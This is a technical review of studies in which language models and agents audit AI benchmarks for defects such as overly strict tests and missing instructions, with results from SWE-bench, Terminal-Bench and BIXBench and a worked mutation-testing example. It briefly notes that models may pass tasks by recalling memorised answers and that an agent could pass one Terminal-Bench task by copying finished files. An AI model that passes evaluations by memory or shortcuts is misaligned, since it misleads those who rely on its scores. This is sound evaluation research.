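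### A newer panel on clear-cut cases

The best scores against engineers' labels come from *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), which looked only for overly strict tests. Its two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, received what a solver sees plus the tests, but not the repository or the reference solution. The prompt asked whether every correct fix by a competent developer who hadn't seen the tests would pass them. Each judge had to list what the tests require, decide which requirements the instructions leave open, and, for each of those, describe a reasonable fix that would violate it. Each judge then gave a score from 1 to 4, and the panel flagged a task if both scores were 3 or more.

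On 206 held-out tasks, the panel flagged 100 of the 112 tasks with known defects (89%) and 4 of the 94 sound tasks (4%). Recall was 97% on SWE-bench tasks and 78% on SWE-Bench Pro tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol alone had 94% recall but flagged 18% of the sound tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 alone scored the same as the panel, so adding the second model never changed a verdict on these tasks.

These results are far better than the earlier ones, but the cases were also easier. A SWE-bench task counted as defective only if all three developers had said that its tests might reject valid solutions and had found no other major problem. A task counted as sound only if all three had found no problem with its tests and at least 90% of the top 30 coding agents had solved it with differing patches. The sample excludes the roughly 42% of the 1,699 tasks whose tests the three developers disagreed about. When Aggarwal and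 Hu ran the same judges on all of SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, the kappa between the two models fell from 0.82 to about 0.6.

A prompt that named the four scores without defining them lowered the panel's recall on the development tasks from 81% to 72%. That is still far above GPT-5.6 Luna's recall of 4 in 56 (7%) with a plain prompt. Stronger models probably explain part of the difference, and asking about a single named defect may explain some of the rest. Showing these judges the reference solution had no measurable effect on recall, unlike in the *SWE-rebench V2* experiment.

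Models may also have seen the answers. OpenAI published all the 2024 ratings, and its February 2026 review found that the leading models it tested could reproduce reference solutions or exact wording from some SWE-bench Verified tasks. A model that remembers the ratings would score well without judging the tasks. This could explain the lower recall on SWE-Bench Pro, but Aggarwal and Hu's explanation fits equally well. They attribute the difference to Pro's longer instructions, which state more of what the tests check.

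The "sound" labels are also less certain because models can recall details from their training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the instructions don't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the name from Django's release notes. A test can therefore have a high pass rate even if it requires details missing from the instructions. In all four of the panel's "false alarms", both models identified a specific choice that the tests require but the instructions leave open, such as an exact error message or the order of a list. Some of these false alarms may be real defects.

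The panel flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 23%, although three developers had approved each one. On average, 31% of the top 30 agents solved a flagged task, compared with 88% for an unflagged task. The gap stayed above 50 percentage points when Aggarwal and Hu compared tasks of similar difficulty. Something about the flagged tasks clearly makes agents fail, and given the February 2026 review, unfair testing is plausibly much of the reason.

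### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's July 2026 audit compared agents and engineers on the same tasks. An automatic filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' earlier attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Two separate reviews then covered those tasks.

In one review, auditor agents opened the repository, ran tests and studied why models had failed. After the agents had made several independent passes on each task, a researcher read their summaries and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five trained software engineers examined each task, and OpenAI escalated disagreements and low-confidence cases for further review. The engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

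The totals look close, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks appear in both. The two reviews must have agreed on at least 163 broken tasks (200 + 249 − 286) and can't have agreed on more than 200. Treating the engineers' verdicts as correct gives these limits for the agents plus researcher:

| Measure, within the 286 flagged tasks | Smallest possible overlap | Largest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
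| Tasks that both reviews called broken | 163 | 200 |
| Recall | 65% | 80% |
| Precision | 82% | 100% |
| Specificity, on the 37 tasks the engineers didn't call broken | 0% | 100% |
| Share of tasks with the same verdict | 57% | 83% |

So the agents and the researcher missed at least a fifth of the tasks that the engineers called broken. Calling all 286 tasks broken without a second look would match the engineers on 249 (87%), so the agent review made the filter's verdicts agree less with the engineers' verdicts.

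That conclusion assumes that the engineers were right, but they may have been too ready to find faults. They reviewed only tasks that had already been flagged, with no sound tasks mixed in to show how often they would raise a false alarm. They sensibly formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis, but they could read it before giving their final label. It is also unclear why 37 flagged tasks are missing from the engineers' total, since OpenAI writes that "not broken" was never the most common label on a flagged task. A severity threshold or the escalation step might account for them.

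The reviews also differed over what was wrong with the tasks. The engineers' judgments overlapped with the agent review's fault categories in 74% of cases. Some of the mismatch is harmless, since overly strict tests are hard to distinguish from instructions that leave out details. The engineers were also more likely to assign several categories to one task.

The largest difference concerned low-coverage tests. Engineers chose these as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, compared with 4.1%, or about 30, in the agent review. One possible reason is that the agents studied common failures, which can reveal an overly strict test but not one that lets a bad solution pass. To find the second kind, a reviewer has to think of an incomplete solution and check whether any test would catch it.

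Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks, so the filter's recall is unknown. If 10% of those tasks were broken, the engineers' total would rise from 249 to about 294, or 40% of the benchmark. Low-coverage tests may be especially common among the unreviewed tasks, because the filter also relied on traces of failed attempts. Mixing a small random sample of unflagged tasks in with the flagged ones would have made it possible to estimate what the filter missed and to check the engineers' reviews for false alarms.

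### SWE-sweep's panel of three models

*SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows the opposite gap, because its engineers saw only tasks that the models had accepted. The benchmark contains 4,068 real bugs from 100 software projects, and an agent has to find and repair them without being given a description. The hidden tests come from the original pull requests, so they can be too strict in the usual way. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each read the issue, the fix and the tests, and decided whether any reasonable fix would pass. A bug stayed in the benchmark only if all three models accepted its tests.

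The rejected examples resemble the defects that engineers find. In one, from the machine-learning tool MLflow, the tests import a small helper function that only the original fix created. In another, the tests require the package installer pip to report version 2.18.1 as exactly (2, 18), although (2, 18, 1) would be just as correct. The panel did accept a test that requires a particular type of error from the numerical library NumPy, because a closely related function already raises it.

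The panel judged about 9,000 candidate bugs. All three models accepted the tests for 76% of the bugs and all three rejected them for 10%. They split on the other 14%, so in more than half of the rejections, at least one model had accepted the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest, accepting 80%, while Gemini accepted 84% and Opus 88%. Each pair of models agreed on 88–93% of the bugs (kappa of roughly 0.56 to 0.71). This agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy, because models can make the same mistakes.

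To check the panel, four reviewers each examined the same 50 bugs, drawn at random from the final benchmark. Each reviewer cast one vote per bug, covering four criteria: whether the bug could be found from the repository alone, whether it was a single bug, whether its tests were fair, and whether those tests preserved existing expectations. Of the 200 first votes, 178 were to accept, 11 to reject and 11 were "unsure". Three of the four reviewers accepted 47 of the 50 bugs. No bug drew more than one objection to the fairness of its tests, and 47 drew none.

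Several features of the design pushed the reviewers towards accepting:

- All four were authors of the benchmark, and they were reviewing bugs that it already included.
- Accepting a bug took them straight to the next one, but rejecting it meant naming a failed criterion and writing an explanation.
- They spent between 0.9 and 2.5 hours on all 50 bugs, or one to three minutes each. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* cites an average of about an hour for annotating a task of this type.

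The first votes are better evidence than the second round, because the reviewers cast them without seeing the verdicts they were meant to check. In the second round, reviewers who had rejected a bug or been unsure read the three models' reasoning and voted again. That reasoning always supported acceptance, since every sampled bug had passed the panel. Twelve of the 22 votes changed to "accept", and the number of bugs with at least three acceptances rose from 47 to 49. Reviewers who had accepted a bug never saw an argument against it and didn't vote again, so the procedure could only raise the acceptance rate. Some of the changes may have been justified, because the models often supplied specialist knowledge that the reviewers lacked.

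Taken at face value, the first votes suggest that few of the accepted bugs have unfair tests, though a sample of 50 can't rule out a defect rate of several percent. The reviewers saw none of the rejected bugs, so the study can't show how many sound bugs the panel rejected. It also can't show that the panel improved the benchmark, because if unfair tests were rare among the candidates, accepting bugs at random would have produced an equally clean sample.

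Lieret and colleagues ran two further checks. In the first, GPT-5.6 Sol worked as an agent with only the repository and the tests, and searched the repository for evidence to support every expectation in the tests. It found full support for 87.6% of the bugs. Lieret and colleagues treat the other 12.4% as an upper limit on the share of bugs with unfair tests, because the agent may have missed some evidence. But the agent could also have accepted weak evidence for a strict test, and the same model had already voted to accept every one of these bugs.

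The second check ran the hidden tests on new fixes. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to repair 684 of the bugs, each in a separate run, given the original issue text and the lines to change but not the tests. It solved 87.3% of them. For those bugs, at least one solution other than the reference copy passes, which reading the tests could not establish. This doesn't prove that every reasonable solution would pass, and a model that has memorized the original fix could pass even an overly strict test.

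## Recovery of defects that benchmark maintainers confirmed

When maintainers publish a corrected version of a benchmark, the changes show which items they thought were faulty and usually what was wrong with them. Researchers can give a judge the original items and check whether it finds the defects that the maintainers or outside experts later fixed. This method doesn't require a new review, and the labels tend to be accurate because people seldom rewrite a task they consider sound.

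A list of corrections is never complete, so a finding that isn't on it may still be right. These studies can therefore measure recall on the known defects, but precision against the list is only a lower limit on true precision. Recall on known defects may also be higher than recall on all defects, because defects that someone has already found are probably easier to find.

### BenchGuard

Tu and colleagues call their auditing tool BenchGuard. Its prompt takes the model through six steps:

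1. Read the instructions and work out what the solver has to produce.
2. Trace the reference solution line by line and compare it with the instructions.
3. Trace the grading script, and check that it tests what the instructions ask for and accepts every valid output format.
4. Look for missing information in the instructions. Ignore details that a solver could discover by opening the files, such as column names, but report unstated choices of method, such as a statistical threshold.
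5. Look for problems in the environment, such as wrong file paths and missing software.
6. Merge duplicate findings, split compound ones and write the report.

One mismatch came from a task in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. The task requires a list of drugs with one SMILES string per line (SMILES is a way of writing a molecule's structure as text). In step 1, the model should note that the output consists of SMILES strings. In step 3, it reads a grading script that searches the lines for drug names, such as "Foscarnet", so a solver that follows the instructions will fail.

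BIXBench, a set of 205 bioinformatics tasks, provides a more independent test. Outside experts had re-reviewed 50 of the tasks and revised 17. Tu and colleagues split these revisions into 24 issues and ran BenchGuard on the original versions of all 50 tasks. Another model then classified each finding as an exact match, a partial match or no match to an expert's issue. The last column below is calculated from the published match rates.

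| Auditor | Exact matches (of 24) | Exact or partial matches (of 24) | Findings on all 50 tasks | Findings on the 33 unrevised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 19 | 66 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 21 | 102 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 23 | 114 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 14 | 43 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 14 | 58 | 28 |
| All five together | 20 | 23 | 383 | 220 |

Running all five models cost less than $15 and raised the number of exact matches from 13 to 20, but it left 383 findings to read. Keeping only the issues that at least three models matched exactly would reduce the reading but leave only 11 matches, fewer than Claude Opus 4.6 found alone.

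The models still averaged 6.7 findings on each task that the experts had left unchanged, compared with 9.6 on each revised task. BenchGuard therefore seems more useful for showing an expert where to look within a task than for deciding which tasks are sound.

Some of the extra findings were probably right. Tu and colleagues spent less than an hour, about 13 seconds per finding, sorting the 272 that matched no expert issue. They attributed most of them to harmless grading quirks, defensible scientific choices and minor points of wording. But 24 looked like reports of real defects, and together they described five distinct problems. In one task, the reference solution drops two samples, KL3 and WL3, that the instructions never mention. All five models reported this. In another, the grader strips the minus sign from a number. If all five problems are real, at least 5 of the 33 tasks that the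 experts left alone were defective.

The experts' list also contains at least one doubtful correction. The experts changed a question to require a decimal proportion instead of a percentage, but its grader already accepted both, so it matters very little if a judge misses this "defect".

The partial matches deserve less weight than the exact ones. Of the 24 expert issues, 21 concern details missing from the instructions, and Gemini 3.0 Flash made 78 complaints of that kind on 50 tasks. With so many complaints, it was likely to identify the right area fairly often, which may be why it has 23 matches including partial ones but only 11 exact matches. The number of exact matches also depends on which model does the matching. The five-model total is 20 with Gemini 3.0 Flash as the matcher, 19 with GPT-5.4 and 17 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tu and colleagues checked the exact matches behind the total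 of 20 by hand and found no mistakes.

They also gave the same audit method to two coding agents, which can explore a benchmark's files themselves. On BIXBench, Codex alone matched 20 of the 24 issues, as many as the five models together, while Claude Code matched 14. On ScienceAgentBench, Claude Code matched 10 of 12 defects and Codex matched 7. An agent can do much better than a single model call, but these samples are too small to show which agent is the better auditor.

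The ScienceAgentBench results can't measure recall independently, because the 12 defects came from BenchGuard's own audit. The benchmark's maintainers confirmed that all 12 are real, but any defect that BenchGuard always misses would not be among them. The results do show that a single run can miss defects BenchGuard is able to find, since four of the five models exactly matched only 7 of the 12.

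Showing the models a program that an agent had written for the task helped on ScienceAgentBench. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both rose from 7 exact matches to 10, and Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 10 to 11. On BIXBench, where the models saw only summaries of the agents' work, Gemini 3.0 Flash rose from 11 matches to 16 but Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 13 to 8. A summary may leave out the choice that would have exposed the defect, though changes of this size could also be partly due to chance.

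### Auto Benchmark Audit

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) replaced the single call with two agents, in a system they call Auto Benchmark Audit. The first agent downloads a benchmark and records where each task's instructions, tests and reference solution are. The second, the auditor, opens those files and reports problems with the instructions, the environment or the grading. Most of the paper's experiments used Claude Opus 4.7.

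Under its severity scale, the auditor imagines giving the instructions, without the tests, to five competent developers in the relevant field, and asks whether most of them would produce a solution that passes. Difficulty alone doesn't count as a fault. A gap is a minor issue if the developers could bridge it with deliberate work, and a major one if no amount of expertise would let them.

The team audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The auditor flagged major issues in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%. The share flagged for major issues ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. These shares may differ from the actual defect rates, because a flagged task is not necessarily defective.

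Some results for individual benchmarks look odd. In PrefCleanBench, the auditor found major issues in 115 of 116 tasks. A bad grading script used by every task could explain this, but the first agent could also have pointed the auditor to the wrong files. On SWE-Bench Pro, the auditor seems more lenient than the engineers in OpenAI's July 2026 audit. It found major issues in 85 of 731 tasks, or 12%, whereas the engineers judged 34% broken.

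The main check on the auditor's recall used Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. The maintainers had proposed fixes to 22 tasks. Wang and colleagues left out four whose fixes they considered routine, and extracted 21 issues from the other 18. For this test, the auditor used Claude Opus 4.6 and could read records of agents' attempts at the tasks. It matched 14 of the 21 issues exactly (67%), or 17 (81%) when partial matches are included.

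In one of the exact matches, the solver has to run Windows 3.11 in an emulator that other programs can send keystrokes to. The tests send keystrokes through a socket at `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`. The instructions never mention that path, and the emulator can receive keystrokes in several other ways.

The 67% recall depends on what counts as an issue. According to the paper's list, one of the 14 matches concerns a test that downloads data from GitHub, which the maintainers' fixes didn't address. Without it, recall is 13 of 20, or 65%. Leaving out the four "routine" tasks has a larger effect. One of them had so little memory that unpacking a software package could crash it, which is a defect from the solver's point of view. Counting each of the four as one missed issue would lower recall to 14 of 25, or 56%.

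The auditor's precision against the fixes, based on 24 findings, was 58% counting only exact matches and 71% counting partial matches too. All 24 findings concern tasks that the maintainers had fixed, so the figures don't measure how often the auditor raises false alarms on other tasks. It also flagged 11 tasks outside the list, seven of them for major issues. Reviewers checked the 11 findings on those seven tasks and judged eight right and one partly right, so most of these findings were real defects that the proposed fixes had missed.

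Wang and colleagues also tested their auditor on BenchGuard's list of 24 BIXBench issues, using the same model and matching procedure. It matched 15 issues exactly, compared with BenchGuard's 13. The gain is small, and the method costs about $0.60 per task, compared with $0.12 for BenchGuard with Claude Opus 4.6. The cost comparison is rough because the $0.60 figure comes from audits with Claude Opus 4.7.

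Reviewers checked 56 major findings from 12 well-known benchmarks by hand and judged 73% of them strictly right and 91% at least partly right. For 30 minor findings, the figures were 63% and 83%. They upheld a finding about a question in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that combines images and text. The question, which comes with an image of Fra Angelico's *Annunciation*, is what kind of building the work was made for. The keyed answer is a royal palace, but the artist painted it for a convent in Florence.

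In one case, the reviewer disagreed with a complaint that looks reasonable. The task tells the solver to cite official sources, but its answer key for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 accepts only a link to a private user's copy, which the auditor called a major issue. A bigger limitation is that the 12 benchmarks included no medical or safety benchmarks, where the auditor found major issues in more than 40% of tasks. The 73% may not hold for those benchmarks.

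All 56 findings came from audits that read only the files. On eight benchmarks, Wang and colleagues also let the auditor read records of agents' attempts, including the agents' actions and the test results. This raised the share of tasks found to have major issues by 8.5 percentage points and lowered the share found to have only minor issues by 2.4 points. Some faults, such as a website that has changed since the benchmark's release, show up only when the task is run. On average, the audits without records also found about half of the major issues that the audits with records found.

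The extra findings may be accurate too. In a hand check of 25 major findings from SWE-bench Verified, all from audits with execution records, reviewers judged 92% strictly right. The records may not explain why this is higher than the 73% in the first sample, because that sample covered 12 benchmarks and this one covered only one.

An auditor may also be more likely to flag a task as defective when it sees that an agent failed it. Wang and colleagues found that their auditor also flagged some tasks that the agents had passed, so it wasn't simply relabelling failures as defects. Seeing a failure could still have made it somewhat more likely to flag a task. Showing it the same record with the pass or fail result switched would test for that more directly.

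They also report that removing the flagged tasks raises average scores, by about 13 percentage points on one data-analysis benchmark. This shows how much the flags could matter if they are right, but it isn't evidence that they are, because removing any group of difficult tasks would raise the average.

### Flagging the right task for the wrong reason

Tu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both checked whether a finding described the defect that someone had fixed. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* also uses this root-cause matching in Task Verification Bench, a test built from defects that maintainers of coding benchmarks acknowledged when they released updates. GPT-5.4, running in Codex, identified between 35% and 60% of the defects in SWE-bench and two separate sets of Terminal-Bench tasks. Scoring only whether an agent had flagged the task overstated detection by up to 54 percentage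 points.

The gap can be that large because a complicated task gives a judge many things to criticize. Suppose a judge reviews 100 defective tasks, flags 90 and names the actual defect in 36. Its recall is 90% by plain verdicts and 36% by root causes, a gap of 54 points. A judge that flagged every task would have perfect recall by plain verdicts without understanding any of them. Counting its false alarms on sound tasks would reveal the problem, but a list of corrections doesn't reliably show which tasks are sound.

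In an independent audit of Terminal-Bench 2, the reviewer had Claude Opus 4.5 rate from 1 to 5 how well each task's tests covered the instructions. The model gave a 3 to a task about extracting moves from a video because the tests required only 90% accuracy. The reviewer rejected this complaint because the instructions state that threshold. The maintainers later repaired the task for an unrelated reason, its reliance on a live YouTube link. A scoring method that compared verdicts with repairs, without checking the reasons for either, would count this false alarm as a success.

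Letting an agent run code doesn't always make it a better auditor. When GPT-5.4 had access to the test harness, the software that runs a solution against the tests, it tended to blame its own code instead of the benchmark. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* calls this "self-attribution anchoring". It probably happens because a failed test usually does mean that the code is wrong, so the agent assumes the test is right and debugs its solution.

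Gemini tended to resist the effect, and the study concludes that the choice of model matters more than the design of the audit. Whose code the model sees may also matter. GPT-5.4's exact matches on ScienceAgentBench rose from 7 to 10 when it saw another agent's program. BenchGuard's prompt told the model to use the program to expose hidden assumptions in the task, and not to assume that the program was correct. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

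The study also found automated audits more promising for defects in a task's text than in its infrastructure. This fits the Terminal-Bench results, where Wang and colleagues' auditor had no findings on any of the four tasks with "routine" fixes to resources or reference solutions. Some defects in text are also much harder to find than others. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) had models compare mathematics problems in ordinary language with their translations into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and found high recall but low precision. The models were far better at finding explicit discrepancies, such as mismatched definitions, than at noticing that a translation had changed the mathematical meaning.

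### Terminal-Bench 2.1

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Terminal-Bench fixes were made. One agent gathered a task's files, records of earlier attempts and user complaints. A second looked for defects and proposed repairs, and a third ran the reference solution and challenged the second agent's conclusions. The maintainers made the final decisions. The resulting version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks.

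Sixteen of the 28 tasks had instructions that didn't match their tests. In 12, something outside the task, such as a software package or a website, had changed since the task was released. Eight had environment problems, mostly too little time, memory or processing power. Some tasks had more than one kind of fault.

Eleven of the tasks came from an earlier audit by the Chinese AI company Z.ai, five from other public reports, and 14 from the model-assisted audit (two tasks appear in more than one of these groups). Because a model helped find some of the defects, the recall figure for Auto Benchmark Audit is slightly weaker evidence. The maintainers hadn't used Auto Benchmark Audit's findings, but Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Wang and colleagues tested against the fixes, was also one of the auditors in Buchanan and colleagues' own evaluation. If the maintainers also relied on Claude Opus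 4.6 to find defects, the list was less likely to include defects that the model tends to miss.

Buchanan and colleagues' workflow flagged 35 tasks, and the maintainers repaired 20 of them. Measured against the final list of 28 tasks, the workflow had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. Buchanan and colleagues don't treat these figures as an independent test, since the workflow helped to create the list. Even so, it missed eight of the 28 tasks.

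Changes in outside software and websites were especially hard to diagnose from the files. Cheaper models that audited the same tasks agreed fairly well on which ones to flag, but much less on which suffered from such changes (a kappa of 0.21 to 0.41). Buchanan and colleagues therefore relied on running the reference solution, because if it no longer passes, something has broken regardless of the auditors' verdicts.

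They ran a better test on Harbor-Index, a collection of tasks from 29 benchmarks. They audited 34 randomly chosen tasks, and the Harbor team reviewed all of them by hand, including those the workflow hadn't flagged. The team confirmed 12 of the 14 flags. It also found three defects the workflow had missed: a wrong reference answer, a grader that gave inconsistent results and a question with two plausible answers. If these defects were in three separate unflagged tasks, recall was 12 of 15 (80%) and specificity was 17 of 19 (89%).

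The team found two more bugs in grading code shared by several tasks, one of which made the grader run the solver's program twice. These bugs affected 13 tasks, including some that the workflow had flagged for other reasons, so 80% overestimates root-cause recall. With only 34 tasks, all these figures are rough, but people also looked for defects that the auditor had missed, which avoids the main weakness of the other studies.

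The repairs to Terminal-Bench also show how much each missed defect mattered. The table gives the share of attempts that passed before and after the repair, averaged over many agents. The first five tasks had the largest gains. In the last three, Auto Benchmark Audit missed the task's only listed issue.

| Task | Passed before | Passed after | Auto Benchmark Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5% | 80% | Found |
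| caffe-cifar-10 | 5% | 69% | Found one of two issues |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5% | 67% | Found |
| sam-cell-seg | 0% | 53% | Found |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15% | 67% | Found |
| query-optimize | 50% | 43% | Missed |
| fix-git | 98% | 95% | Missed |
| train-fasttext | 5% | 3% | Missed |

The five tasks with large gains account for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks, and the auditor had found a defect in each of the five. In polyglot-c-py, for example, the test failed any solution that left another file, such as a compiled program, beside the source code. The three missed defects had little effect on scores. So on this benchmark the auditor was better at finding defects that distorted scores than its 67% recall suggests, though eight tasks is a small sample to generalize from.

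Pass rates fell on ten of the 28 tasks. The largest fall, from 53% to 37%, was on a task whose grader had been accepting wrong outputs because a broken environment left it without a correct answer to compare against. Most of the other falls were small enough to be due to chance.

If the 61 unchanged tasks had stayed as easy as before, the repairs would have raised the average score by about four percentage points. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1 points, according to the May release note from Terminal-Bench (2026). The two weakest of the 19 agents that Buchanan and colleagues tested scored slightly lower after the repairs. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable did little for agents that could rarely solve hard tasks.

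The repairs barely changed the agents' rankings. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.958, where 1 means identical order, and no agent moved more than three places. Much of this stability was to be expected, because the two versions share 61 identical tasks and the agents differ a lot in ability. Either version is adequate for identifying roughly which agents are strong, but the repairs matter more for comparing two similar agents or measuring how many of the tasks an agent can do.

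The maintainers' own records sometimes give different accounts of what was wrong with a task. In query-optimize, the solver has to speed up a database query. According to the May release note, the instructions asked for one dialect of the database language SQL while the tests expected another. According to Buchanan and colleagues' November paper, the tests required the database file to stay unchanged, which the instructions never mentioned. Both faults may have existed, but an auditor that reported only one would match one account and miss the other. The two sources also differ on how many tasks had changed dependencies, with nine in the release note and twelve in the paper.

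The choice of repair can also be debatable. Where the instructions and tests disagreed, Z.ai rewrote the instructions to state what the tests check. Terminal-Bench 2.1 more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because describing the tests can reveal part of the answer. An auditor that suggests the other repair has still found the mismatch, so a fair comparison should compare the problems identified, not the proposed fixes.

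Version 2.1 probably has defects too, judging by the independent audit with Claude Opus 4.5. That audit assessed only test coverage and gave 15 tasks a score of 3 or lower. The reviewer confirmed problems in ten of them, rejected the reported problems in two and lacked the expertise to judge three. The lowest score went to fix-git, one of the tasks where Auto Benchmark Audit found nothing. The agent has to recover lost changes to a website, but a visible folder contained finished copies of the files, so it could pass by copying them. Version 2.1 fixed that task but not another in which the reviewer had confirmed a problem. In that task, the reference solution accepts some internet addresses that the instructions exclude, and no test checks for them.

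## Whether tests would catch an unwanted change, checked by breaking the code

Experts and maintainers can label only the defects they have noticed. But researchers can find out for themselves whether a test suite would catch an unwanted change. They break the program on purpose, run the tests and see whether any fail.

This method is called mutation testing. A tool or a language model makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate change, such as `>` in place of `>=` or a deleted statement. If a test that passed on the original program fails on a mutant, the tests have caught, or "killed", that mutant. A mutant survives if every test still passes.

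### A worked example

Suppose a shop gives its members 10% off, up to a maximum of $50, and all its prices are whole dollars.

```python
def final_price(price, member):
    cut = 0
    if member:
        cut = price // 10
    if cut > 50:
        cut = 50
    return price - cut
```

The shop has one test:

```python
assert final_price(600, True) == 550
```

Ten percent of 600 is 60, the cap lowers that to 50, and the member pays 550. The test passes, and it executes every line of the function. Here is what happens when the same test runs on three mutants:

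| Mutant | Change | Value returned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `cut = 50` becomes `cut = 60` | 540 | Caught |
| B | `price // 10` becomes `price // 5` | 550 | Missed |
| C | `cut > 50` becomes `cut >= 50` | 550 | Impossible to catch |

Mutant B doubles the discount on most purchases, but the cap hides this from the test. A second assertion, `final_price(200, True) == 180`, would catch the mutant, which returns 160 for that call.

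Mutant C is an equivalent mutant, meaning that it behaves the same as the original despite the change to its code. The two versions take different paths only when `cut` is exactly 50, and the mutant then sets it to 50 again. No test can catch this mutant, so its survival doesn't indicate a weakness in the tests.

The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests catch. In the example it is 1/3 with mutant C included and 1/2 without it. Leaving out equivalent mutants gives a fairer score, but no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave the same. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) therefore ask a language model to write a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant. Such a test proves that the mutant isn't equivalent. If the model doesn't produce one, the mutant may be equivalent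 or just hard to catch.

The score also depends on how the mutants were chosen. A fourth mutant that gave everyone the members' discount would survive too, lowering the score from 1/2 to 1/3 without any change to the test. According to *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), mutants written by language models that can read the existing tests survive more often than mutants written by models that can't. The same suite can therefore have very different scores against two sets of mutants, so a score means little without a description of how the mutants were made.

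### Why line coverage is a weak substitute

Mutation testing is slow because the tests have to run again for each mutant. Line coverage needs only one run, so many teams use it instead. The basic problem with line coverage is that a test can run a line without checking its result. The shop's test has 100% line coverage but never checks the discount rate.

The same thing happens in industrial code. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system that creates mutants that no existing test catches and then writes tests to catch them. Of its 571 new tests, 277 added no line coverage, so a team that kept only tests that added coverage would have thrown away almost half of them.

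The statistical evidence is more mixed. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated two well-known studies of human-written tests, but used test suites that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods with known bugs. A suite counted as detecting a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version of the method and failed on the buggy one.

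When the models wrote their tests from the fixed code, models with higher coverage also tended to detect more bugs. Across 13 model settings (two models ran both with and without reasoning), bug detection had a correlation of 0.86 with branch coverage, which counts the outcomes of each decision in the code, and also 0.86 with the mutation score. Branch coverage therefore did as well as mutation testing at ranking models. The correlation was 0.62 for statement coverage, which is close to line coverage, and 0.57 for modified condition coverage, a stricter measure. With only 13 data points, these differences are uncertain.

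Within a single model's suites, coverage and mutation scores were both weak predictors of bug detection, with correlations for coverage typically below 0.2. This is limited evidence against either measure, because each model setting wrote only one suite per method from the fixed code. The main analysis therefore compared suites for different methods, and some bugs are harder to trigger than others. It doesn't show whether either measure can identify the better of two suites for the same method.

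Coverage was weakest as a guide when the models wrote tests from the buggy code. In one example, a method should treat two pieces of text as equal if they have the same contents, but the buggy version returned false when they were stored in different types of object. The model treated this as intended and wrote a test that requires the method to return false. That test runs the faulty line, so the line counts as covered.

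Mutation testing has the same limitation because it treats the current program as correct. If the shop had meant to give 15% off, a test expecting 180 would still catch mutant B, but it would also fail when somebody corrected the rate. Charoosaei and colleagues measured how often model-written tests accept a fault and reject the correct code in this way. They put faults into 145 past code changes in SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects, and had a language model write tests for the faulty versions. Depending on the project, 8–17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, while only 2.4–4.8% exposed the fault. They followed the usual way of generating tests, in which the model revises a test until it passes on the code it was given. This accounts for part of the imbalance, because a test that exposes a fault tends to be changed until it passes on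 the faulty code.

### Asking a judge to predict the result

A judge could save the cost of running the mutants if it could tell from the code which ones the tests would catch. The prompt should ask for details that a run can later confirm or refute. For the shop, it could be:

> You are given a function, its tests and one edit. Nobody asked for any change in behaviour.
>
> 1. List the behaviour that must stay the same, one rule per line.
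> 2. Does the edit break any of these rules? If so, give an input, the output before the edit and the output after it. If the output is the same for every input, answer "no difference".
> 3. Which assertion would fail? Quote it, with the value it expects and the value it would receive. If none would fail, answer "none".
> 4. Explain why in one or two sentences.
> 5. Give a verdict: caught, missed, no difference or cannot tell.

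The next step is to run the tests on the original program, to check that they pass, and then on each mutant. Suppose the judge gives the answers below.

| Mutant | Judge's verdict | Value the judge predicts | Result of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Caught | 540 | Caught, 540 |
| B | Caught | 480 | Missed, 550 |
| C | No difference | 550 | Test passes, 550 |

The judge is right about two of the three mutants, but it missed the only real gap in the tests, so its recall is zero. The predicted value explains the mistake. The judge worked out that mutant B gives a discount of 120, then subtracted that from 600 without applying the cap. If it had answered only "caught", nobody could tell whether it had misread the function or the test. Predicted values also reveal correct verdicts based on wrong reasoning.

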